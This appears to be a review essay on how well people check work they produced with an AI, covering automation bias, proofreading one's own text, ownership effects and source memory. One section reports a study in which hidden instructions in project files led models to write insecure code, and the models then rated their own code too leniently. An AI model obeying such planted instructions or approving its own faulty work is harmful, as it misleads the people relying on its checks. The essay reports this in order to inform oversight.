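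The experiment is too weak to show that understanding an AI makes people worse at checking its output, but it gives a reason to doubt that understanding is enough to check it well. Knowing that a language model produces several suggestions and that a filter removes some doesn't tell a writer which of the rest contain a misspelt word. Python skill, by contrast, directly helps a programmer judge whether a function is correct.

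### When people resist the machine

People follow machines more in some cases than in others. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a piece of student work. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. In one version the mark was too harsh, because four answers were correct and the work deserved 8. In the other it was too lenient, because only one answer was correct and the work deserved 2. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

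When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI corrected it less than those who believed it came from a colleague. Their own marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair one, compared with 1.38 points in the colleague group. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's average gap. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no detectable difference.

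The additional gap in the harsh version is good evidence of automation bias, since the work and the mark were identical. But it is small compared with the gap that remained when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark. Much of the mark's influence may have come from seeing any mark at all, which would be anchoring. Goulas and colleagues could not measure that effect because no group marked the same work without a suggestion.

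The study attributes the teachers' deference to harsh AI marks mainly to a belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is doubtful, because the teachers answered the questions about competence after marking, and in both versions they rated the AI as less able than the colleague. The evidence that teachers deferred differently to harsh and lenient marks is stronger than the evidence for why they did. Teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology showed clearer deference to harsh AI marks, though it is uncertain whether they really differed from other teachers.

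Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After answering, the cadets received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

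On the easier trials, people could check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier trials that included AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. So even the public, who deferred more, usually did not adopt the AI's error.

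Both groups also failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as aversion to algorithms. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which people's first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to switch. The comparison covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier trials in which cadets received AI advice.

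The cadets' behavior is stronger evidence that people can base their trust on an adviser's record. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not assign anyone to training. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public. Everyone in the experiment committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think first. People who start from an agent's draft usually don't take this step.

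*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite bias in professional radiologists, who gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve their performance on average.

### Co-producers and people who only review

Automation bias can explain how a co-producer runs her tests, feels confident and approves a faulty function. But the crowdworkers and the teachers show that people also miss a machine's errors in work they had no part in making. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) gives a particularly clear example because it also describes unaided judgement. People choosing among job candidates showed little bias on their own, but they followed the recommendations of a severely biased simulated AI around 90% of the time.

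Automation bias alone therefore doesn't make a co-producer a worse checker than an outsider. It may even reduce the benefit of bringing in an outsider, because two people who both treat passing tests as proof that the refund function works would both miss a bug that the tests don't catch.

Automation bias would put a co-producer at a disadvantage compared with an outsider only if working with the agent strengthened the bias. It might, because she has spent forty minutes reading the agent's explanations and any error she finds means more work for her. But she has also seen the agent forget the discount codes and get the rounding wrong, which could make her more suspicious of the final version than an outsider who sees only the finished function. Beck and colleagues found no such effect after three wrong figures, and the evidence from Dissanayake and colleagues is too limited to show how long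 any renewed caution lasts.

None of these experiments had co-producers and outsiders check the same output. Dissanayake and colleagues' design could fairly easily be extended with a second group of programmers who have similar Python skills but did not direct the agent. They would receive the agent's defective functions, the task descriptions and the passing checks. If they resolved clearly more of the 71 silent defects than the original participants, who resolved 28, directing the agent would be a likely cause of the difference.

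## Whether people miss errors in their own work

Directing the agent could make the programmer a worse checker just because the function is now partly her own work. Writers often ask a colleague to read a draft because they no longer see its mistakes. There are two different explanations for this. One is overfamiliarity, where the writer knows the text so well that she reads what she meant to write instead of what is on the page. The other is leniency, where she reads the page correctly but accepts weaker reasons for her own choices than she would for someone else's.

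Overfamiliarity mainly hides slips. If the programmer renames a variable and mistypes it in one place, she may see the name she intended. But overfamiliarity can't explain why she overlooks the double postage refund. She never thought about orders returned in two parcels, so she has no correct version in mind to see instead. Leniency could explain it, if she approves her own function because "the totals look right" but would want a better reason before approving a colleague's.

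Leniency should also lower both her catch rate and her false alarm rate, while overfamiliarity should lower only the catch rate.

### Proofreading one's own essay

Two psychologists tested overfamiliarity in 1993. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, they proofread their own essay, another participant's unfamiliar essay, or another participant's essay after studying an error-free version of it. The errors included real words in the wrong place, such as "student like" for "student life".

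People found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. Familiarity alone doesn't explain this, because people found more errors in another person's essay if they had first studied an error-free version of it.

In a second experiment, the participants waited two weeks before proofreading, and the disadvantage disappeared. The psychologists concluded that extreme familiarity had probably caused it, not anything special about knowledge that people generate themselves.

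Other research on familiarity is contradictory, according to the review in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*. Reading a passage beforehand made proofreading faster and more accurate in some experiments but made people miss more errors in another. That experiment tested people on single sentences from the essays they had read, which may explain the difference. Typing out a passage made people more likely to notice misspellings in it, but writing their own essay from its information did not.

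Three decades after the original experiments, another team repeated the comparison while tracking people's eye movements. Their first experiment found no disadvantage in proofreading one's own writing. In the second, participants studied their own texts to become overly familiar with them, which produced a weak disadvantage that was not statistically significant. Time and attention made a clearer difference, since students who spent longer proofreading and looked at more points in the text found more errors. Students also missed wrong words more often than misspellings.

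The newer experiments make it hard to defend the general claim that people can't proofread their own work. Writers may still be at a small disadvantage, especially with a page they have just finished or have reread many times. All of these experiments used surface errors, and someone could be good at catching those but bad at checking whether an argument holds or a function meets a requirement, or the reverse.

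An experiment on collaborative writing comes closer to work with an AI, because the participants had not made the errors themselves. A computer program altered function words (short grammatical words such as "of" and "the") in a passage the participant had written and in a passage by someone else. Each altered word was still a real word, so an ordinary spell-checker would have had trouble finding it. Participants noticed these errors more easily in their own passages, apparently because an error they didn't make stands out in a text they know well. The results suggested that this advantage shrinks when other changes make the text less familiar.

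If this carries over to AI, someone who asks a model to polish a paragraph she wrote may be better than a stranger at noticing that the model changed "now" to "not". She would lose much of that advantage if the model rewrote the whole paragraph.

### An argument disguised as someone else's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues used short logic problems to test whether people are lenient toward their own arguments, which they tricked participants into reviewing. NHPR's *The Selective Laziness Of Human Reasoning* (2016) gives an example in which a shop sells apples, among other things, and none of the apples are organic. Participants had to choose what follows for certain. They could conclude that some of the fruit is not organic, but not that none of the fruit is organic, since the shop might sell organic pears.

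The trick worked as follows:

1. Participants solved five problems, choosing one of five answers to each and writing down their reasons.
2. They then saw the same problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer and with a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could change their minds.
3. For four of the problems, the reminder was accurate, and the researchers had written the other argument themselves.
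4. For the remaining problem, the researchers swapped the answers. They told the participant that she had given an answer she had not given, and presented her real answer and argument as the other person's.

About half of the participants did not notice the swap, which psychologists call choice blindness. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 237 and 174 people, and based their main results on those who had not noticed.

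| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not notice the swap | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 41% | 43% |

The second experiment also measured how critical people were of arguments they knew were their own. Before the steps above, participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, which they could change when they wrote down their reasons. On the problem that the researchers later swapped, 20% of the people in the table whose first answer was wrong changed it, as did 24% of those whose first answer was right.

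We can treat these figures roughly as catch rates and false alarm rates. While justifying their own answers, people caught 20% of the wrong ones and had a false alarm rate of 24%, so their reasoning did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When they thought the argument was someone else's, they caught 69% and had a false alarm rate of 43%. They became harsher overall, as the leniency explanation predicts, but also better at telling good arguments from bad.

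The main analysis is open to objection because it left out participants who said they had noticed the trick. When the researchers described it at the end, 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second said they had spotted it. People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice (64% against 41% in the first experiment). *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a blog post about the paper (Neuroskeptic, 2015), therefore suggests that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. A programmer who has just spent forty minutes on a function is probably more like the people who noticed.

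The exclusions may also have removed many people who had been fooled. In the first experiment, only 32% of those who said they had noticed the swap could identify the problem involved, and guessing at random among the five problems would be right about 20% of the time. Trouche and colleagues accepted this loss to be confident that everyone left had been fooled.

Inertia is a more serious problem. The swap gave people a different answer to keep, so someone who sticks with whatever answer she is told is hers will "reject" her own argument every time. This matters for the paper's finding that the share of correct answers on the swapped problem rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment. Of the 108 people, 64 had answered wrongly, and the researchers then presented the right answer to them as their own. If all 108 had kept the answer attributed to them, 59% would have ended up correct without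 any reasoning.

But inertia doesn't explain why people gave up their own wrong arguments more readily than their right ones. It also doesn't explain why accuracy rose on the four problems without a swap, where keeping the same answer would have left accuracy unchanged. The experiments are decent evidence that people judge an argument more accurately when they think it comes from someone who disagrees with them, but the 56% and 58% probably overstate how harshly they judge it.

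### Authorship or agreement

The swap changed both who had supposedly written the argument and whether the participant thought she agreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe earlier research in which people examined an argument only superficially when they agreed with its conclusion, whoever had made it. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* also describes studies in which people rated everyday arguments as better when the claims matched their own beliefs.

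If agreement causes the leniency, people would be lenient towards anything they already believe, including their own work. Once the programmer thought the function was finished, she would be lenient towards the agent's reasons as well as her own. An outside reviewer would have an advantage only until he made up his mind, and might lose it if she told him the function works and only needs a quick look.

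An experiment to separate the two causes would have to show people an argument for an answer they still hold and vary only its stated author. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) varied the stated author in a different task, in which participants rated the logic of 32 comments on news headlines. The researchers attributed the comments to a human, an AI, the two together or nobody in particular, and these labels biased participants' judgements. But the researchers never labelled a comment as the participant's own.

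### Work an AI wrote on request

Neither the proofreading experiments nor the disguised arguments involved an AI, so what they imply for AI-written work is an inference.

Overfamiliarity should be weaker, because the person did not compose the text and has a less definite idea of what it was meant to say. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gives this some indirect support. Students who programmed with ChatGPT retained less than students who could use Google but no AI. A person who remembers less of the code is less likely to see what they remember instead of what is there. However, overfamiliarity might return after ten rounds of revision, and it could affect the instructions even when it doesn't affect the code. If the programmer wrote "refund the postage on returns" and meant once per order, she may later read that meaning into her sentence and miss that the agent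 could reasonably have understood it differently.

Her leniency should depend on whether she treats the reasoning as her own. She decided that the function should round the total, and had a reason for it. The agent decided where in the code to add the postage, so she has no argument of her own to defend there. We would therefore expect her to be more critical of the postage step than of the rounding, provided she realises that the agent made a choice. If leniency depends more on agreement than on authorship, the difference should be small, because by the time she approves the function she believes both parts are right.

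People who use AI seem to regard less of the result as theirs. In the ChatGPT experiment, students with ChatGPT considered 44.6% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 80.8% among those without it. Only two of the 29 students with ChatGPT claimed sole authorship, compared with half of the 26 without it. If people are more lenient toward work that feels like their own, a co-producer might judge AI-written code more strictly than code she wrote alone, though perhaps still less strictly than a stranger's code.

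Editing AI-written text may restore people's feeling that it is their own. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised AI-written text to fit their personal style. They judged the result to be as representative of their style as their unaided writing, although by the researchers' measurements it was still closer to the AI's text than to their own. People who recognize their own style in a paragraph might well be as lenient with the model's claims as they are with their own.

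Feeling that work is one's own is also different from accepting responsibility for it. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), 30 participants felt less that the code was theirs as the AI contributed more, but remained about as willing to be accountable for it. A developer who feels this way has less to defend but about as much to lose from a mistake, so she could be a fairly good checker, though whether she is remains unknown. A direct test would disguise the finished function, as Trouche and colleagues disguised the arguments, and ask the person who directed the AI to review it as a colleague's work.

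### Asking the AI to check its own work

If the programmer's own check is weak, she could quickly ask the agent whether the function is correct, but AI models can also be lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models released in 2024 and 2025 rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. Each item appeared either in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, or as the model's own earlier output in the same conversation.

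Models often rated the same item as more correct or less risky when it appeared to be their own, though not every model did so on every task. In one test, instructions hidden in a project's files led models to write insecure code. The models were five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as their own earlier work.

The models' ratings rose more for faulty code than for correct code, so the models also became worse at telling the two apart. In one comparison, a working piece of code got a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 92% when it rated its code in a follow-up message, and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Giving models more room to reason before answering did not consistently help.

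Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias depended mainly on where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the code. People in the disguised-argument experiments, by contrast, responded to what the researchers told them about who had written each argument. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in newer models that work for hours is uncertain.

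Moving the code to a new conversation, which Khullar and colleagues describe as relatively easy, avoids most of this bias. But the model still isn't an independent reviewer, because it has the same gaps in its knowledge, and a misunderstanding that caused an error may also hide it. Similarly, the reader in the earlier worked example found few of the errors on her second pass that she had missed on her first. If the programmer pastes in her original request as the standard to check against, she also repeats her failure to mention orders returned in two parcels.

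A different model is more likely to notice different things. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Some of that gain may come from making more attempts rather than from using different reviewers. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, which add up when several systems comment on the same paper.

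The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. The refund function has the same kind of fault. No line in the request is wrong, and a human or AI reviewer can find the problem only by thinking of a case that nobody wrote down.

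## Effort, ownership and the value people put on shared work

The forty minutes the programmer spent steering the agent could also bias her in favour of the function, because people tend to value things more once they have worked for them. The best-known evidence for this comes from studies of discussion groups, storage boxes and paper cranes. These findings are hard to apply to work with an AI, since people often use an AI to save effort.

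### Effort justification

Effort justification means valuing something more because one worked or suffered for it. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills invited 63 college women to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. A third joined straight away, a third first had to read five mildly sexual words aloud to the experimenter, and the rest first had to read aloud twelve obscene words and two vivid sex scenes from novels.

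All the women then listened to the same recording, which they believed was a live meeting of their new group. The researchers had made it as dull as they could, with speakers who mumbled, contradicted one another and left sentences unfinished. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales. Those who had gone through the severe initiation gave an average total of 195.3, compared with 171.1 after the mild initiation and 166.7 after none.

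Aronson and Mills attributed the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A woman who had embarrassed herself to join a boring group could not easily deny the embarrassment, so she decided that the group was better than it sounded. The researchers assigned the initiations at random, so a stronger wish to join cannot explain the higher ratings.

*The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) modified the experiment to rule out other explanations. Kamau repeated it with 70 people in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (2013) and found that the effect of severity depended on whether people also received a reward for completing the initiation.

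Aronson and Mills found that the mild initiation made no appreciable difference, which they attributed to how little it demanded of the women. Typing requests to an agent for forty minutes may also demand too little for people to feel much need to justify the effort, though they might feel that need after a week of it.

### The IKEA effect

People also value things more when they made them. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, named this tendency after the furniture company whose customers assemble what they buy. In their experiments, people bid their own money for an object, so they had a reason to bid what it was worth to them.

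| Object | Who bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain storage box | People who had assembled it | $0.78 |
| Identical box, already assembled | People who had only inspected it | $0.48 |
| Beginners' origami | The people who had folded it | $0.23 |
| The same beginners' origami | Other people | $0.05 |
| Experts' origami | Other people | $0.27 |

The beginners seemed unaware that they were overvaluing their work. In a small follow-up, 14 students bid an average of 19 cents for their own paper cranes and expected the average student at their university to bid 21 cents. If co-producers are like these students, asking them to allow for their own bias may not help much, because they think others would value the work about as highly as they do.

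People who built a small Lego set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's set, but among people who built a set and then took it apart, the two bids did not differ significantly. The effect also faded when people did not finish what they were building. This suggests that the effect depends on success as well as effort. Mochon, Norton and Ariely later found that feelings of competence helped to explain why people put a higher value on what they had made.

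The programmer might therefore value the function most just after the tests pass, which is when she has to review it. She may have found it easier to criticise the agent's earlier versions because they were plainly unfinished.

*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supported the original finding. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) cites further experiments with music playlists, presentations and software as signs that the effect extends beyond physical objects.

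### Ownership and the belief that careful work is better

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, whatever its legal status. Pelled describes three sources: knowing the thing well, controlling it and putting something of oneself into it. None of these requires much labour. An editor can feel that a headline she chose in three seconds is hers, or work all day on a report that she thinks of as her employer's.

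People also use effort as a clue to quality, because they believe that careful work tends to be better. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic. Unlike effort justification, it applies to other people's effort too. An outside reviewer who hears that the programmer spent forty minutes on the function might also think better of it, with some reason, since she fixed two real errors in that time. The programmer's opinion is biased only if it is higher than that of someone who knows the same facts but did none of the work.

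### From higher value to missed errors

The argument that effort weakens oversight is that co-producers value an output more because they worked on it, so they examine it less strictly and report fewer of its faults than an outside reviewer would.

Effort probably does not raise the value people put on everything they make. In *MyPortfolio*, Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022) tested this with investment portfolios, whose worth depends on risk and return rather than taste. Each participant followed instructions to build one of two portfolios, then received both and put a value on each. People felt more attached to the one they had built, but they valued it only 0.14% more, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The estimate was precise enough to make a difference of more than about half a per cent unlikely. Participants also expected similar risk and return from both portfolios, and were no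 more reluctant to sell the one they had built after a loss.

This is good evidence that people can feel attached to something and still judge it accurately. The refund function is more like a portfolio than a paper crane, because it either pays customers the right amount or doesn't. But Brunner and colleagues' participants copied a portfolio someone else had designed, so a poor result would not have been their mistake. The programmer decided how the function should round, so finding a fault there would mean admitting she was wrong.

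There is even less evidence that valuing something makes people overlook its defects. Someone who pays 30 cents extra for a box she built may still notice that one side is crooked. Norton and colleagues asked people for bids but didn't ask them to list faults. Aronson and Mills came closer to testing this, because their recording was full of contradictions and unfinished sentences, but they asked the women how good the discussion was and didn't ask what was wrong with it. The women who had gone through the severe initiation may have missed the contradictions, or they may have noticed them and minded less.

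Valuing the work could also make a co-producer check it more carefully. A programmer who is proud of a function and expects colleagues to associate it with her has good reason to run another test.

### Less effort and less ownership with an AI

All of this assumes that co-producers work hard and feel that the result is theirs, but both are often less true when people work with an AI. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write three professional texts of at least 200 words each. They wrote an email unaided, a proposal with an AI that suggested the next sentence on request, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma.

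| Compared with the unaided email | Proposal with AI | Cover letter with AI coach |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (7-point scale) | −1.03 | −0.85 |
| Workload (7-point scale) | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| Quality (7-point scale) | −0.28 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Share of text from accepted suggestions | about 31% | about 28% |

Some of the fall in ownership may be due to the type of text, because everyone wrote the email unaided and nobody wrote the proposal or cover letter that way. Average ownership was still above the middle of the scale in every group.

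The participants made fewer edits when they had the AI. The researchers counted edits from keystrokes, including insertions, and a person who accepts a suggested sentence doesn't have to type it. The lower count therefore may not mean that participants checked the text less carefully.

Half of the participants also supplied a sample of their writing, which the AI used to match their style. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points, even though they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI, and it did not noticeably change their workload. If attachment does weaken checking, style matching could weaken it even when people have put in little effort.

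More effort does not always bring more ownership. In Qin, Chen and colleagues' *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), 46 people read two opposing articles and then wrote an argumentative essay with an AI. The AI based its suggestions on the full articles for one group, and only on the passages each person had highlighted for the other.

| Average per person | AI used full articles | AI used highlights |
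|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 6.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Passages highlighted | 7 | 23 |
| Ownership (7-point scale) | 4.80 | 3.72 |
| Edits while writing | 1,847 | 588 |
| Share of essay left as the AI wrote it | 71% | 92% |

The people who put more work into reading felt less ownership of their essays. Qin and colleagues think these people highlighted passages to feed the AI rather than to understand the articles. Time spent supplying an AI with material may do little to make people feel that the result is theirs.

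The difference in edits is large, but it is weak evidence about checking. The groups did not differ significantly in how much of the accepted AI text they revised. Qin and colleagues also did not record whether the edits corrected mistakes or only changed the wording.

### Leading the work or confirming it

People seem to feel more ownership of work they lead than of work they only approve. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people in August 2026 to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. People tended to feel that the work was theirs if they had led it, gone through several versions or rewritten the text, but not if they had merely approved the AI's suggestions. One respondent who had reviewed the output said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge."

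Rejecting bad output helped some people feel that the work was theirs, because it helped them see what they wanted instead. The programmer's two corrections may have had this effect, in which case the agent's visible mistakes made her more attached to the function as well as more wary of the agent.

People could also feel strong ownership of work beyond their own abilities. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the high-ownership task without AI, compared with 63% for the low-ownership task. Two respondents had used AI to illustrate stories they could not have illustrated themselves. This could be a problem for oversight if people are proud of work whose faults they lack the skill to see, though many people who can't draw can still tell when a picture is wrong.

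One respondent did not understand much of a codebase made with AI and did not feel responsible for it. Seo, Deldari and Mentis, by contrast, found that people's willingness to be accountable for code stayed about the same even as their sense of ownership fell. Perhaps people who feel less ownership of code remain willing to be accountable for it only while they still understand it.

The survey can suggest such explanations but not test them. Only 64 people described at least one task, most respondents were heavy AI users from the researchers' networks, and they chose which tasks to describe. They may have taken the lead on work they already cared about and delegated tasks they didn't want to do, such as writing emails.

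Experiments that assign people to a way of working avoid this problem. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people for new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. In one group, each person gave an idea of up to ten words and the AI rewrote it. In another, the AI offered analogies and asked questions while the person developed the idea. People in the group that answered questions felt more ownership of their ideas, by 0.57 standard deviations.

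The researchers also read 20 conversations from each AI group. In 90% of the conversations where the AI rewrote the idea, the person accepted the rewrite without developing it further. This may have been a sensible choice rather than a sign of indifference, because experts rated the rewritten ideas clearly higher than ideas from people who worked without AI.

Effort, measured as reported workload, explained only 3% of the variation in ownership across all participants. Another group received suggestions and had to work them into the idea themselves. They found this much more demanding than having the AI rewrite the idea, but did not feel significantly more ownership.

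Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, studied the quality of the finished work. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story unaided and then another with ChatGPT 3.5 in one of three ways. Some students could only confirm or reject what the AI produced. Others came up with the idea and the outline, then left the drafting and editing to the AI. The rest worked with the AI throughout.

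The three ways of working took about the same total time. Students who only confirmed were less satisfied with the process. Their stories also scored 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale than those of students who worked with the AI throughout, after adjusting for students' unaided stories. Most of the gap came from lower scores for interest and coherence.

An attentive person could have rejected incoherent text, so the result may mean that confirmers let more faults through. But Hosanagar and Ahn had told confirmers not to contribute ideas, so a student who noticed that the ending made no sense could reject it but not suggest a better one. The stories may have been worse because the students could not repair faults they had noticed.

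### When people think an AI did the creative part

People may put in less effort when they believe that an AI has done the interesting part. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes a preregistered experiment with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. All participants read the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half were told that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half that AI software had.

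Participants who thought an AI had written the slogans found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. About 26% of all participants wrote a slogan of their own, and the AI label lowered the share who did by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13% in relative terms.

Participants, however, rated the same slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. A reviewer who believes an AI wrote the work might put in less effort but approve less readily. Whether that would catch more errors is unknown, because the slogans contained no planted faults and the harsher ratings may have been unfair.

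The participants judged slogans they had no part in making, so they were closer to outside reviewers than to co-producers. A co-producer who had asked an AI for slogans and chosen one from a list of ten might feel differently about it.

### Attachment and indifference

A co-producer who feels that the work is hers may become attached to it and explain away its faults, while one who feels that it belongs to the AI may not care enough to look for them. The table shows the pattern we would expect from the findings on ownership, though no experiment has tested the whole pattern.

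| How the person took part | Likely ownership | Likely weakness as a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the AI's finished work | Low | Reads little of it |
| Planned the work and left the AI to carry it out | High for the plan, lower for the rest | Defends the plan and skims the rest |
| Steered the AI through several versions, or rewrote its draft | High | Excuses faults in her own choices |
| Had the vision but not the skill | High | Is proud of work she may be unable to judge |

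The division between a plan and its execution fits what writers say about ownership. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 writers who had used an AI and found that their sense of ownership could rest on style, concept or effort, so a writer can feel that she owns the concept but not the sentences.

Attachment and indifference both lead a person to reject less, so they would be hard to tell apart in a record of approvals. They should look different when somebody else reports a fault. If the fault affected orders returned in two parcels, an attached programmer would argue that customers hardly ever do that, while an indifferent one would forward the complaint to the agent without reading it.

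Someone who feels that the work is hers has probably followed it more closely and may understand it better, but she also has more reason to defend it. It is still unclear which effect is larger, because these studies of effort and ownership measured feelings, bids, edits and the quality of the result, not how many errors people found. Dissanayake and colleagues did count missed defects, but they did not compare people who lead with people who only confirm.

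The refund function could suffer from both problems. The programmer will probably judge the postage code, which she left to the agent, more strictly than the rounding she chose. That strictness can help her catch the double refund, which is in the postage code, but only if she cares enough about the agent's part to read it closely.

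## Mistaking the AI's contributions for one's own

The programmer can be stricter with the agent's part of the refund function only if she knows which part that is. This is easy for the code, because the agent wrote nearly all of it. It is harder to tell who made the decisions behind the code. Suppose the agent proposed early on that the function should run whenever a parcel arrives, and she agreed without much thought. That decision later causes the double postage refund. If a colleague asks about the decision a week afterwards, she may well remember it as her own.

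### How people work out where an idea came from

Source memory is memory for where an idea or text came from. It can fail even when item memory, the memory of the idea itself, is perfect. A programmer may remember exactly what triggers a function and still be wrong about whether they or the AI suggested it.

According to the source monitoring framework, the dominant account of source memory in psychology, people infer where a thought came from by examining their memory of it. They consider how much sensory detail the memory has, when and where the thought seems to have occurred, what they felt, and whether they remember working it out. An idea the programmer struggled with for ten minutes should come with a memory of the struggle. When these details are too faint to identify the source, people rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind.

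Working with an AI makes these cues less useful. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, point out that a model's suggestions fit the user's topic, often appear in her document, and can be edited immediately, so they may feel like her own work. The suggestions are also fluent, and people tend to take ease of reading as a sign that they produced something themselves.

People make similar mistakes when they work with other people. Zindulka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out an experimenter's material, and later got the source of much of it wrong. People also unknowingly claim one another's ideas as their own after brainstorming together.

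### Who had the idea, a week later

To measure how much people confuse an AI's contributions with their own, Zindulka and colleagues gave 184 adults in the United States and Britain eight practical problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants entered five ideas of one to three keywords. They had to paste the ideas from a chatbot for half of the problems and worked alone on the rest. They then wrote one sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again using the chatbot half of the time, so an idea and its sentence could come from different sources.

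About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences, without the original keywords, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
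| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The paper's headline results are in odds, which are easy to misread. Compared with all-human work, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower in the reverse case. This doesn't mean that people were right only 5% of the time. In all-human work they were right 92.4% of the time and wrong 7.6%, which makes the odds about 12.2 to 1. The conversion then goes as follows:

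- Odds that are 95% lower: 12.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.61
- As a probability: 0.61 ÷ (1 + 0.61) ≈ 38%

The same steps for the reverse case give about 63%, which matches the 64.0% in the table apart from rounding.

When people had written the sentence themselves, they claimed the AI's idea as their own in 62% of cases. They identified its source correctly in the other 38%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

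| | The idea was the person's | The idea was the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| The person wrote the sentence | 92% | 62% |
| The AI wrote the sentence | 64% | 21% |

People had some memory of which ideas were theirs, because in both rows they claimed their own ideas more often than the AI's. But who wrote the sentence affected their answers about as much as who had the idea. They seem to have reasoned that an idea was probably theirs if they had written the sentence.

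Zindulka and colleagues conclude that consistent workflows support memory, and suggest that when attribution matters, people could do each piece of work entirely alone or entirely with AI. The conclusion about memory is doubtful. Someone who knew who had written a sentence but remembered nothing about the idea behind it could assume that both had the same source. They would then be right about the idea whenever the workflow was consistent and wrong whenever it was mixed. The test also encouraged this assumption by showing people the sentences without the ideas. Keeping to one way of working might still make people's attributions more accurate, but partly because the assumption would then be correct.

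Participants also overestimated their own accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative, so someone who got 50 answers right would guess 56 for ideas and 53 for sentences.

People's confidence in individual answers was least useful where they made the most mistakes. When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, people were slightly more confident about the idea's source when they were wrong than when they were right. When the person had supplied the idea and the AI had written the sentence, confidence was unrelated to accuracy. If people marked only the ideas whose source they were unsure of, they would therefore miss many of their mistakes.

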